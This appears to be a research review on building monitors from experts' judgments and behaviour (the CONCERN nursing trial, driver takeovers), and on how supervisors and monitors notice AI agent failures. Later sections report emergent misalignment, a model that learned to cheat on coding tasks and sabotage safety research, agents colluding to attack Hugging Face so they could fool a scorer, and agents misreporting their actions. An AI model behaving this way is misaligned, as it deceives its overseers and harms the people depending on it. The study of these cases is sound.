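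Speed is another problem. The eight-billion-parameter model took 2.35 seconds to give its full answer, longer than the median 1.63 seconds before the hazard comes into view. The median time from precursor to collision was about 2.9 seconds, so a driver would have about half a second to act after the model answered. A four-billion-parameter model answered in 1.49 seconds, and faster hardware would speed up both.

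### What experts judge

Experts can also give judgments without explaining them. A nurse might rate 200 patients from 0 to 10 for risk, using whatever she notices. A regression of her ratings on recorded features, such as heart rate and age, then gives a formula that can rate new patients without her. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. Because the formula is fitted to her ratings, not outcomes, developers can build it before they have collected many failures.

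A model of an expert's judgments is often more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from personality test scores whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, while linear models of those judgments averaged 0.31.

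The model wins by being consistent. Suppose a nurse rates a patient 6 on Monday morning and would have rated an identical patient 4 at the end of a night shift. Her formula gives both patients the same rating. We can split her ratings into the part that the formula reproduces and a remainder, and her accuracy is then

r(nurse) = c × r(formula) + √(1 − c²) × r(remainder)

Each r is a correlation with the outcome, and c is the correlation between the nurse's ratings and her formula's. Suppose c is 0.8 and the formula's correlation with the outcome is 0.40. If the remainder of her ratings is pure noise, their correlation with the outcome is 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.32, which is lower than the formula's because the formula leaves out the noise.

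But the remainder also contains anything real that she noticed and the record lacks. In this example, she would match her formula if the remainder had a correlation of about 0.13 with the outcome. If that correlation were 0.10, she would score 0.38 and still lose to the formula, but a forecast that combined her judgment with the formula would reach 0.41, so she would still have something to add. Losing to the formula shows only that the noise in her judgment reduced her accuracy more than her extra knowledge improved it.

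Rare cues are the most likely to be lost. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate, and five of them have normal readings but show an unusual sign, such as fluttering eyes. The nurse catches all five, along with 50 of the other 95. A formula modeled on her judgments is more consistent and catches 60 of the 95, but it misses the five because the record has no field for eyes. If both raise the same number of false alarms, the formula performs better, catching 60 patients to her 55. A hospital that used the formula and also let the nurse report unusual signs would catch 65.

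Adding a field for fluttering eyes might not be enough. If the sign appears in one patient in a thousand, a sample of 200 rated patients will contain no examples about four times in five, and the regression can't estimate a weight for it. It would be better to ask the nurse about the sign and add it as a rule.

Later work supports the general advantage of these models but suggests that the experts' weights contribute less to it than they appeared to. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis of 249 judgment tasks from 86 articles, found that replacing people with linear models of their judgments usually improved accuracy. But in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared Goldberg's results with those of much cruder formulas. Random weights, with only their signs chosen sensibly, gave a correlation of 0.30,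 and equal weights gave 0.34. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. It seems that the clinicians' knowledge of which scores mattered, and in which direction, was useful, but their sense of how much each one mattered added little. When a designer has plenty of recorded outcomes, it therefore makes more sense to fit the monitor to those than to an expert's ratings.

*INSIGHT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments to train a vision-language model for driving. One person looked at each of 1,000 road images for up to five seconds and marked the area most likely to become hazardous. Two others reviewed 100 of the images. Chen and colleagues then trained the model to point to the marked spot and explain the danger, and it came closer to the marks than the original model did. This measures agreement with the annotators, because nobody checked the marks against what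 happened next on the road. A model trained this way can learn the main annotator's skill, but it can also learn to miss the hazards that person misses.

### What experts do

The warning system CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) estimates a patient's risk from the extra checks and notes that worried nurses make. The system uses records nurses already keep, so they don't have to rate their worry or describe a cue.

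Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, describe what the model takes into account:

- how often staff measure each of five vital signs, and whether they take all five together or just one
- whether they do this at unusual times
- comments that nurses attach to a reading
- medicines given as needed, and scheduled medicines withheld
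- how often nurses write notes, and whether the notes mention things such as pain, an abnormal mental state or a general concern

The model counts heart-rate measurements but ignores the heart rate itself. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who checks a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires only every six. In another example, a nurse withholds a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient's heart rate is around 60 when it is usually about 90. A simple score might well ignore a rate of 60 because it is normal for most people, but the nurse knows it is low for this patient, and the record of the withheld dose reflects that knowledge.

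In another example, nurses told the researchers that they often comment on an oxygen reading when they have to keep turning up the patient's oxygen supply to hold the reading at a normal level. The patient is getting worse despite the normal reading. A monitor that used only the reading would miss the decline, but CONCERN can detect it from the comments.

CONCERN can therefore respond to cues that nobody has listed. If a patient's eyes flutter and the nurse starts checking her every hour, the extra checks raise her estimated risk even though the record has no field for eyes. But the system can show a doctor only that the nurse is behaving as if something were wrong, not what the nurse saw.

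Every hour, the system sorts patients into green, yellow or red for low, increased or high risk. The colour appears beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and they can click on it to see which factors contributed to the rating. The system does not interrupt them with an alarm. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow. On a ward of 30, that means about six to eight yellow patients at a time and usually no more than one red.

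The 2021 modelling study put CONCERN into one statistical model with two vital-sign scores, MEWS and NEWS. It tracked death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, rapid response calls and unexpected transfers to intensive care. With the other two scores held constant, patients with a red CONCERN rating had 6.69 times the risk of such an event. The equivalent figures were 1.74 for a high MEWS and 1.59 for a high NEWS. This is good evidence that nurses' behaviour contains information that these scores lack. It doesn't show that CONCERN would add anything to a machine-learning score such as eCART, which nurses' labels did not improve. Some of the outcomes, such as rapid response calls, are also decisions that a worried nurse can prompt, as with the Mayo Clinic's worry rating.

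Rossetti and colleagues also report that CONCERN gives 42 hours more warning than MEWS or NEWS. The figure comes from their finding that a red CONCERN rating was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high MEWS or NEWS score was about an event six hours away. It does not mean that CONCERN flags each patient 42 hours sooner. The difference also depends partly on where each score sets its threshold for high risk, since a stricter threshold makes a warning more informative however far away the event is.

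### The CONCERN trial

Few warning systems of this kind have had a large randomised trial. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports one, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. The trial ran for a year in each of two American health systems. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to display the ratings and 37 to continue with usual care. They analysed 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with orders not to resuscitate.

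| Outcome | CONCERN displayed (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Developed sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | about 8.6% shorter |

Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but their averages and their adjusted ratio of 0.914 both correspond to a reduction of about 8.6%. The trial found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

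The effect on deaths is very large for a coloured icon. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 22% to a 47% reduction, so chance is unlikely to explain it. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. Those rates are unadjusted, and the usual-care group included 12 intensive care units while the CONCERN group included nine. Applying the adjusted reduction to the usual-care rate gives about one death avoided for every 300 patients.

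The trial's result is harder to interpret because the analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event. The 181 and 265 deaths therefore exclude patients who first had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unanticipated transfer. Someone who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, so a system that sent more dying patients to intensive care could lower the death count without saving anyone.

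Reclassification probably doesn't explain most of the difference in deaths. At usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, so it had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than expected. Even if all 58 of those patients had later died, more than half of the gap would remain. The adjusted results show roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers, so reclassification could explain more of the gap there. But it could explain the whole gap only if practically every extra patient transferred had died, which is very unlikely.

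In *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, Lee, Cato and colleagues examined patients' outcomes after such transfers in 1,013 hospital stays. Patients from CONCERN wards were less likely to die in hospital and had shorter stays than those from other wards. This is reassuring, but CONCERN may either have got patients to intensive care in time to help them or have sent less seriously ill patients who would have survived anyway. Comparing deaths among all patients on both kinds of ward, whether or not they were transferred, would avoid this problem.

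The trial compared CONCERN with usual care. Staff on the CONCERN units also had training, posters and colleagues who promoted the system, and they knew they were using it. Some of the benefit could have come from this extra attention to deterioration. To isolate the value of nurses' behaviour as a signal, a trial would need to give the usual-care units the same training and a similar icon based on vital signs.

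An earlier trial suggests that an accurate alert is not enough to improve outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of ward patients who triggered an automated alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But telling a nurse about the alerts did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. That system gave nurses a computer's warning about patients they were already looking after. CONCERN instead mostly shows doctors which patients the nurses are worried about. Rossetti and colleagues point out that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk. If so, CONCERN mainly strengthens the reporting of worry, which is where the Dutch ward studies found the biggest loss.

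The rise in transfers to intensive care may be how the system saves lives, since patients who arrive sooner have a better chance. But intensive care beds are scarce, and a patient who doesn't need one may keep out another who does. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, thinks hospitals should add intensive care capacity before adopting CONCERN. The raw figures suggest that this would be affordable, with about one extra transfer for every 570 patients. After adjustment, it is closer to one in 330. The shorter stays seen in the trial would also free some beds, though not necessarily in intensive care.

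### When the signal could disappear

CONCERN depends on nurses watching their patients and being free to act on what they see. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying that the system would not work without nurses' decisions. A hospital that used the trial as a reason to employ fewer nurses would weaken the system it was relying on. Overstretched nurses make fewer extra checks, so their patients would look safer to CONCERN even as the risk of missing something rose.

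Busy shifts already cause a milder version of this problem. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not part of the trial team, says nurses often record vital signs later when their patients are sicker and the shift is hectic. The model would then receive evidence of their worry late. Recording habits also vary between hospitals, wards and nurses on the same ward, so a model trained in one place may make errors in another. Gleason adds that a relative, care technician or doctor can prompt the extra checks. The system therefore picks up other people's worry as well as nurses', which may improve its predictions but makes it a less pure measure of nurses' expertise.

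Automation could remove part of the signal. If a wireless sensor records every patient's heart rate once a minute, the number of readings no longer depends on whether anyone is worried. Rossetti and colleagues expect manual entries to fall as more devices send data directly to the record, but think nurses will add more comments and highlights to compensate. Withheld medicines would also remain informative as long as nurses decide when to withhold them. Notes are more vulnerable, because if software drafted a full note for every patient every few hours, their frequency would no longer reflect nurses' concern. A standard phrase about pain might also appear whether or not the nurse thought it important.

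Showing nurses the rating can also change the behaviour it measures. A nurse who wants a doctor to come might learn that a few extra entries turn the icon yellow. Gleason suggests this might be useful, as an easier way to express worry. It is more dangerous if a green icon reassures a slightly uneasy nurse, because she may then check the patient less, and the lack of checks will keep the icon green.

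The researchers anticipated that recording habits might shift, so the original plan, according to Rossetti, allowed them to release a new version of the model every three months. They checked the model's performance partway through the trial, concluded that it needed no update, and kept the same version to the end. That is some evidence of stability, but the trial lasted only a year at each site, and habits could take longer to change.

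A fitted formula records an expert's judgment at one point in time and can run after the expert leaves. CONCERN needs new expert behaviour every hour, which makes it harder to maintain, but it can respond to a new kind of problem as soon as nurses do, while the formula can't be updated until someone collects new ratings.

### Drivers who take over

Drivers also leave a record of their concern when they take control from driver-assistance software. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) used such takeovers to test VLAlert, a system that decides from dashcam video when to warn a driver. Once a second, it chooses between staying silent, observing and alerting. When it observes, it examines the next stretch of video more closely, so it can delay an uncertain warning until it has more evidence.

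The researchers trained VLAlert on 6,406 clips of crashes, near-crashes, other anomalies and ordinary driving, and tested it on 221 recordings of driver takeovers confirmed by experts. It gave an alert within the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of the recordings, compared with 74.2% for Open-BADAS, the best of the other systems. A model trained on accidents therefore learned something that also predicts when drivers become uncomfortable.

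Without a count of false alarms, the 88.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that alerted at random in 35% of all seconds would also hit at least one of any five seconds about 88% of the time. VLAlert did better than the other systems on F1, which penalises false alarms, scoring 0.69 against 0.59 for Open-BADAS. But in the main test on crash and anomaly clips, only about 19% of the seconds it flagged fell in the period when a warning was due. A further step merges these signals into fewer warnings, so a driver would not hear all the false ones. Even so, the system is much better at catching dangerous moments than at avoiding false alarms.

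The option to observe helped only slightly. With it, the decision step had an AUC of 0.73 for individual seconds. When Wang and colleagues retrained the step with only silence and alerts, the AUC was 0.71 or 0.73, depending on how they relabelled the uncertain moments.

A takeover test also can't show what the warnings would add to the driver's own judgment. In all 221 recordings the driver noticed something and acted, so a warning was least necessary in these cases, unless it would have prompted the driver to act sooner. Warnings would be most valuable when a driver should have taken over and didn't.

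Takeovers could be more useful as training data, though Wang and colleagues did not use them that way. Each one marks a moment when a person decided to take control from the software, which makes it close to a direct record of what people think the software has missed. The data would still need expert review, because drivers also take over to change their route or because they prefer to drive.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

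A company that supervises coding agents could use any of these methods. In the invented billing example, an agent can't find a configuration file and makes one up. A programmer could turn that cue into a rule that flags any file created after a failed search. Or the company could ask reviewers to rate a few hundred partial logs for risk, then train a model to predict their ratings. That would suit a new kind of agent with few recorded failures, but the model would also learn the reviewers' mistakes, such as trusting any run that passes its tests.

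The company could also record what supervisors do while an agent works, such as pausing it, opening a file it has just changed, or asking why it took a step. Like a nurse's extra checks, these actions could reveal worry about problems that no rule covers.

This would be harder than in a hospital. Ward policy guarantees every patient a minimum number of checks, so extra ones stand out. Many agent runs get no human attention until they finish, and some developers look only at the result. If supervisors watch one run in ten, the absence of an intervention in the other nine is not evidence that those runs are going well. A model trained on all ten would learn to treat unwatched runs as safe. To avoid this, the company would have to record which runs someone was watching and train the model only on those. It would also need people to keep watching some runs after the monitor was in place, or it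 could not tell when a new version of the agent began to fail differently.

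## Whether people can learn to foresee AI failures

A monitor that learns from supervisors' judgments will inherit their mistakes, so it matters whether people who work with AI can learn to tell when it is about to fail. Like nurses and fire officers, they need reliable early signs and enough practice with good feedback to develop skilled intuition. This is harder with AI because developers replace the models every few months, while house fires and sick babies behave much as they did 30 years ago.

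### How regular the failures are

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is random. They ran most tasks at least 30 times and split the error into squared bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that doesn't. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose two coding agents each have to pass two software tests. The first always fails test A and always passes test B. The second passes each test half the time. Both fail one test per run on average, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 0.5. A supervisor would soon learn to check the first agent's work on test A, but could not tell from the second agent's record which test it would fail next.

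In the models Hägele and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the random share of the error grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one family of open models, larger versions became more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. This is discouraging because supervisors would most like some warning on long and difficult tasks. The tested models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed.

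People may still be able to foresee a failure once a run has started, even if outcomes vary randomly between runs. A doctor may be unable to predict on admission which surgical patients will get an infection, but a nurse can still see one developing. Similarly, an agent might invent a missing file on one attempt and find the real one on the next, and a programmer reading the log could spot the invented file before it caused damage. Hägele and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs, but not whether the logs contain early signs of failure.

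The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed do use such signs. They became suspicious when a run or conversation went on abnormally long, and one said that an agent starts doing things nobody asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. Data from Hägele and colleagues only partly support this cue. Longer runs of the same task were less consistent than shorter ones but scored about the same on average. Long runs may therefore look like a warning sign mainly because hard tasks take longer. However, the benchmark runs may have been too short to show the drift that developers describe.

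Some evidence suggests that AI failures are quite regular, but it is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been settled, and found that the errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. However, if two forecasters independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 points in the same direction, even though neither made a mistake that anyone could have learned to expect. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which would make their errors more alike.

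### Expecting AI to fail where people do

Regular failures are useful only to someone who learns the right pattern, and people tend to start with the wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

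For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. When it did, they were sometimes badly wrong. Seeing a correct answer to a question about consumer spending made people more confident about basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the spending question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out which position one footballer ended up in after a series of swaps but failed an almost identical problem about another player, though a person who could solve one would almost certainly solve the other.

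Vafa and colleagues used these judgments to estimate what people would expect of eight models. They gave a model *b* points for a right answer and α(1 − *b*) for a wrong one, where *b* is the probability people assign to the model answering correctly, then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. When α was 1, which weights trust in right answers and doubt about wrong ones equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When α was 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

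The models barely differ in the second ranking, with all eight scoring between 0.379 and 0.392. With α at 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. This implies that, on average, people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed, and the much smaller Alpaca roughly 61%. They gave every model a better than even chance on those questions, which is a clearer finding than the ranking. But they had seen only one answer and got no feedback, so the study measured first impressions rather than what people can learn.

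In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that one reason for such errors is that people assume tasks that are hard for them are also hard for AI. ChatGPT answered 82% of 414 school maths questions correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the questions. Participants still expected it to do worse on the questions people found harder.

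Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether practice corrects this. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and after each choice they learned whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems labelled blue and 23% of those labelled green, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI.

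| How the researchers presented the AI | Participants | Ended with the best policy | Ended by using the AI for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a name and a humanlike manner | 59 | 55% | 34% |
| As a neutral "black box" | 58 | 73% | 15% |

Most participants learned the pattern, and more did so when the AI seemed less human. The task was much easier than supervising a real system, because the problem types were labelled, the success rates never changed and the feedback was immediate. It was still not trivial, because someone who split the 30 blue problems evenly between people and the AI would expect about 12 successes from people and 10 from the AI, a gap small enough to be hidden by chance. Some participants who chose badly may therefore have reasoned well from unlucky results.

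People don't always judge AI by human standards of difficulty. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The belief that an AI good at one task will also be good at others may be harder to correct. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people hold this belief even after seeing evidence against it.

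### When nobody notices the failure

Outside experiments, people often get no feedback when an AI fails. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled 62,557 of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one common type of failure, the AI gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

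Accepting a wrong answer is worse for learning than getting no feedback, because the user counts the failure as a success. If a model fails on 10 of 100 tasks and the user notices only two of the failures, the user could conclude that the model is 98% reliable when it is 90% reliable, and each unnoticed failure would strengthen that belief.

The 79% figure probably overstates the problem, because a user can notice a failure without saying so. In the most common type, the user left. In 63% of all conversations, including those without failures, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%.

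Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it break. Programmers may therefore get better feedback than most users. But tests that pass can mislead them, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents run. One estimated that an agent's explanation of its actions was wrong about 10% of the time, but stated so confidently that "you don't get to know".

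Better feedback might help people work with AI, though the evidence is thin. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the 74 studies in a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. That review found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people working with AI outperformed the better of the two by 0.12 standard deviations, while without feedback they did worse by 0.17. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

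The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the combination gained 0.30, while with explanations alone it lost 0.31. Explanations may be useful only to people who can find out when they are wrong. Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, since none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback. The pessimistic average comes mostly from experiments that gave people little chance to learn, so we can't conclude from it that people are unable to learn.

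### When a new model arrives

As models improve, people also get less practice at recognising model failures. Suppose a developer gives an agent ten tasks every working day for three months, or about 600 tasks. If 5% fail and the developer notices half of those failures, that is 15. If the 15 are spread across five kinds of failure, the developer has seen each kind about three times by the time the next model arrives.

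How much of that knowledge remains useful depends on which failures the new model shares with the old one. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old user messages to newer models and labelled the answers the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the decline was much larger for some problems than for others.

| Problem in the answer | Original ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
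| Drifting off topic | 3.7% | 0% |
| Letting the conversation stall | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Making an unstated assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Answering without asking for clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Giving more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

The new answers did not drift off topic, so learning to watch for drift would not have helped users, but learning to check whether the model had guessed at their meaning still would have. Potts and Sudhof add that most of the newer models' failures were also invisible, but their method almost guaranteed this because each exchange ended with the new answer, before the user could object.

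*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to think that some patterns survive. When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Someone who moves to a newer model from the same company may therefore recognise many of its mistakes. But the 97% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how many old failures a new model fixes. A user who still expects the fixed failures will raise false alarms.

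### Specialists caught by surprise

AI researchers have also failed to foresee how models would behave. Owain Evans and his colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Evans said the team had asked people to predict the result without telling them it had already happened, and the respondents did not expect it. He called this "a little survey", so it is weak evidence about researchers in general. However, he also knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

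The effect disappeared when the team removed the flaws from the code, and it mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a security class. Researchers at Anthropic, who knew from this surprise what to look for, then found the effect in more realistic training, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research.

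That may not be enough to recognise the next case. Evans says Anthropic had also trained internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so it could test for dangerous abilities. These models had become somewhat misaligned too, and the people using them hadn't realised.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, has described five things she got wrong before the investigation began. She thought that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted the answers to their test. In fact, about 1,200 agents had found a way to message one another, and most of those that took part in the attack wanted information that would help them fool the automated scorer.

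Cotra had seen reports that agents were leaving notes for each other. She thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries that agents routinely write for themselves when they run short of memory. Her experience with normal agents gave her a harmless explanation for a real warning sign. This is one specialist's recollection, so it doesn't measure how well specialists predict. She was also interpreting incomplete reports of past events rather than predicting, and a list of surprises leaves out whatever she got right.

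### Knowing the task and knowing the model

Researchers have rarely tested whether experienced users predict a model's errors better than newcomers. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from about 21,000 conversations in an expanded version of the same collection. An AI model rated how skilfully each person used ChatGPT. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled.

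This evidence for expertise is partly circular, because the ratings depended on whether users questioned and refined the answers. Objecting to a mistake therefore both raised a user's rating and made the failure visible. The most skilled users also had failures in 64% of their conversations, against 24% for the least skilled, probably because they attempted harder tasks. Across all conversations, about 14 in 100 had a wholly invisible failure for the most skilled users and 21 in 100 for the least skilled, a much smaller gap than when only conversations with failures are counted. The study also measured whether people reacted to failures, not whether they foresaw them.

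It might not be hard for people to predict a model's failures better than the model itself does. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports research in which models, including GPT-5, predicted their own failures barely better than chance. But a predictor trained on records of past failures would be harder to beat.

Potts and Sudhof measured people's skill with AI, not their knowledge of the subject. **Model expertise** is knowing how a particular system tends to fail. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described a "sense of familiarity" with what an agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right, and used it to decide how much guidance to give. **Task expertise** is knowing the work itself, such as medicine or programming. An accountant can spot the wrong tax on an invoice without knowing which model produced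 it.

Task expertise should carry over to a new model better than model expertise, because what counts as good work stays the same. In the billing example, the invented configuration file would worry an experienced programmer whichever company had made the agent. Similarly, the radiologists who recognised some healthy patients when all eight models had diagnosed a collapsed lung needed to understand chest X-rays, not the models. People have to relearn model expertise to the extent that the new model fails differently.

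Some of what experts learn from people's work doesn't apply to AI. A maths teacher knows which problems pupils find hard, but in the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux this would not have helped predict where ChatGPT went wrong. The teacher could still have marked its answers. An editor may have learned that polished prose usually comes from a careful writer, whose facts need less checking, but an AI can produce polished prose with invented facts. Experts who judge the work directly are therefore more reliable than those who rely on signs of the author's competence.

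Task expertise also depends on continuing to do the task. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level" because they had not written it. That developer might become worse at programming after a few years of only reviewing an agent's code, though not because of another change of model.

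## What supervisors of AI agents notice and what monitors notice

AI companies have detailed records of how people supervise agents, and in a few cases people and automated monitors have judged the same events. One of the largest records comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer.

### Experienced users interrupt more often

In early 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, they interrupted about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for people who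 had used it around ten times.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more often because they have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. If so, they are learning to anticipate the agent's failures. But the increase could also come from a change in how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, they have to interrupt to stop a bad one, so interruptions can rise even if they are no better at spotting trouble.

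The published figures allow a rough check on the mechanical explanation. Suppose experience made no difference to how often people interrupted in either mode, and all sessions had the same number of turns. If an increase in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions alone raised interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the rest. A gap that large seems unlikely. However, many users allow whole classes of commands without turning on full auto-approval, so manual approvals probably fell by more than these figures show.

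Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. These users may not be typical, either. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. They may also be less patient. As with drivers in a hazard perception test, a person who reacts more often may have a lower threshold for reacting rather than a better ability to spot problems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same numbers that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

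Many interruptions have little to do with foreseeing a failure. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic did not split these reasons by users' experience. If the 32% applied to experienced users, they would interrupt to correct the agent or give it context in about three of every 100 turns.

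The study doesn't show whether the interruptions were right. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how many of the interrupted runs would have failed, and how many failures occurred in the 91% of turns that experienced users left alone. Hospitals can't answer the first question, because treatment changes the outcome, but a software company often can. It could copy the agent's files and conversation at the interruption, run the copy several times without the user's comment, and count the failures.

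Better agents can reduce interruptions even as their users gain experience. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent can also raise a problem itself. As tasks became more complex, its requests for clarification increased faster than people's interruptions. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

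### Defects that pass every check

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supervisors catch mistakes deliberately planted in a coding agent's work. The researchers asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

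In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not have revealed it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They fixed 75% of those in the refund task but only 8% in the hardest task. They worked in two rounds, each with one silent defect, and saw their first-round results before starting the second.

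| How far participants got with the silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Almost every participant checked something, but many checks were too general to reveal the defect, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, the participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't understand what the result meant.

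The improvement in the second round suggests that people can learn quickly from feedback, but participants may have learned about the experiment as well as the agent. One said the first results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers at work rarely get such a clear warning, so the first round's 28% may be closer to ordinary practice for tasks like these. However, another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked important work more carefully.

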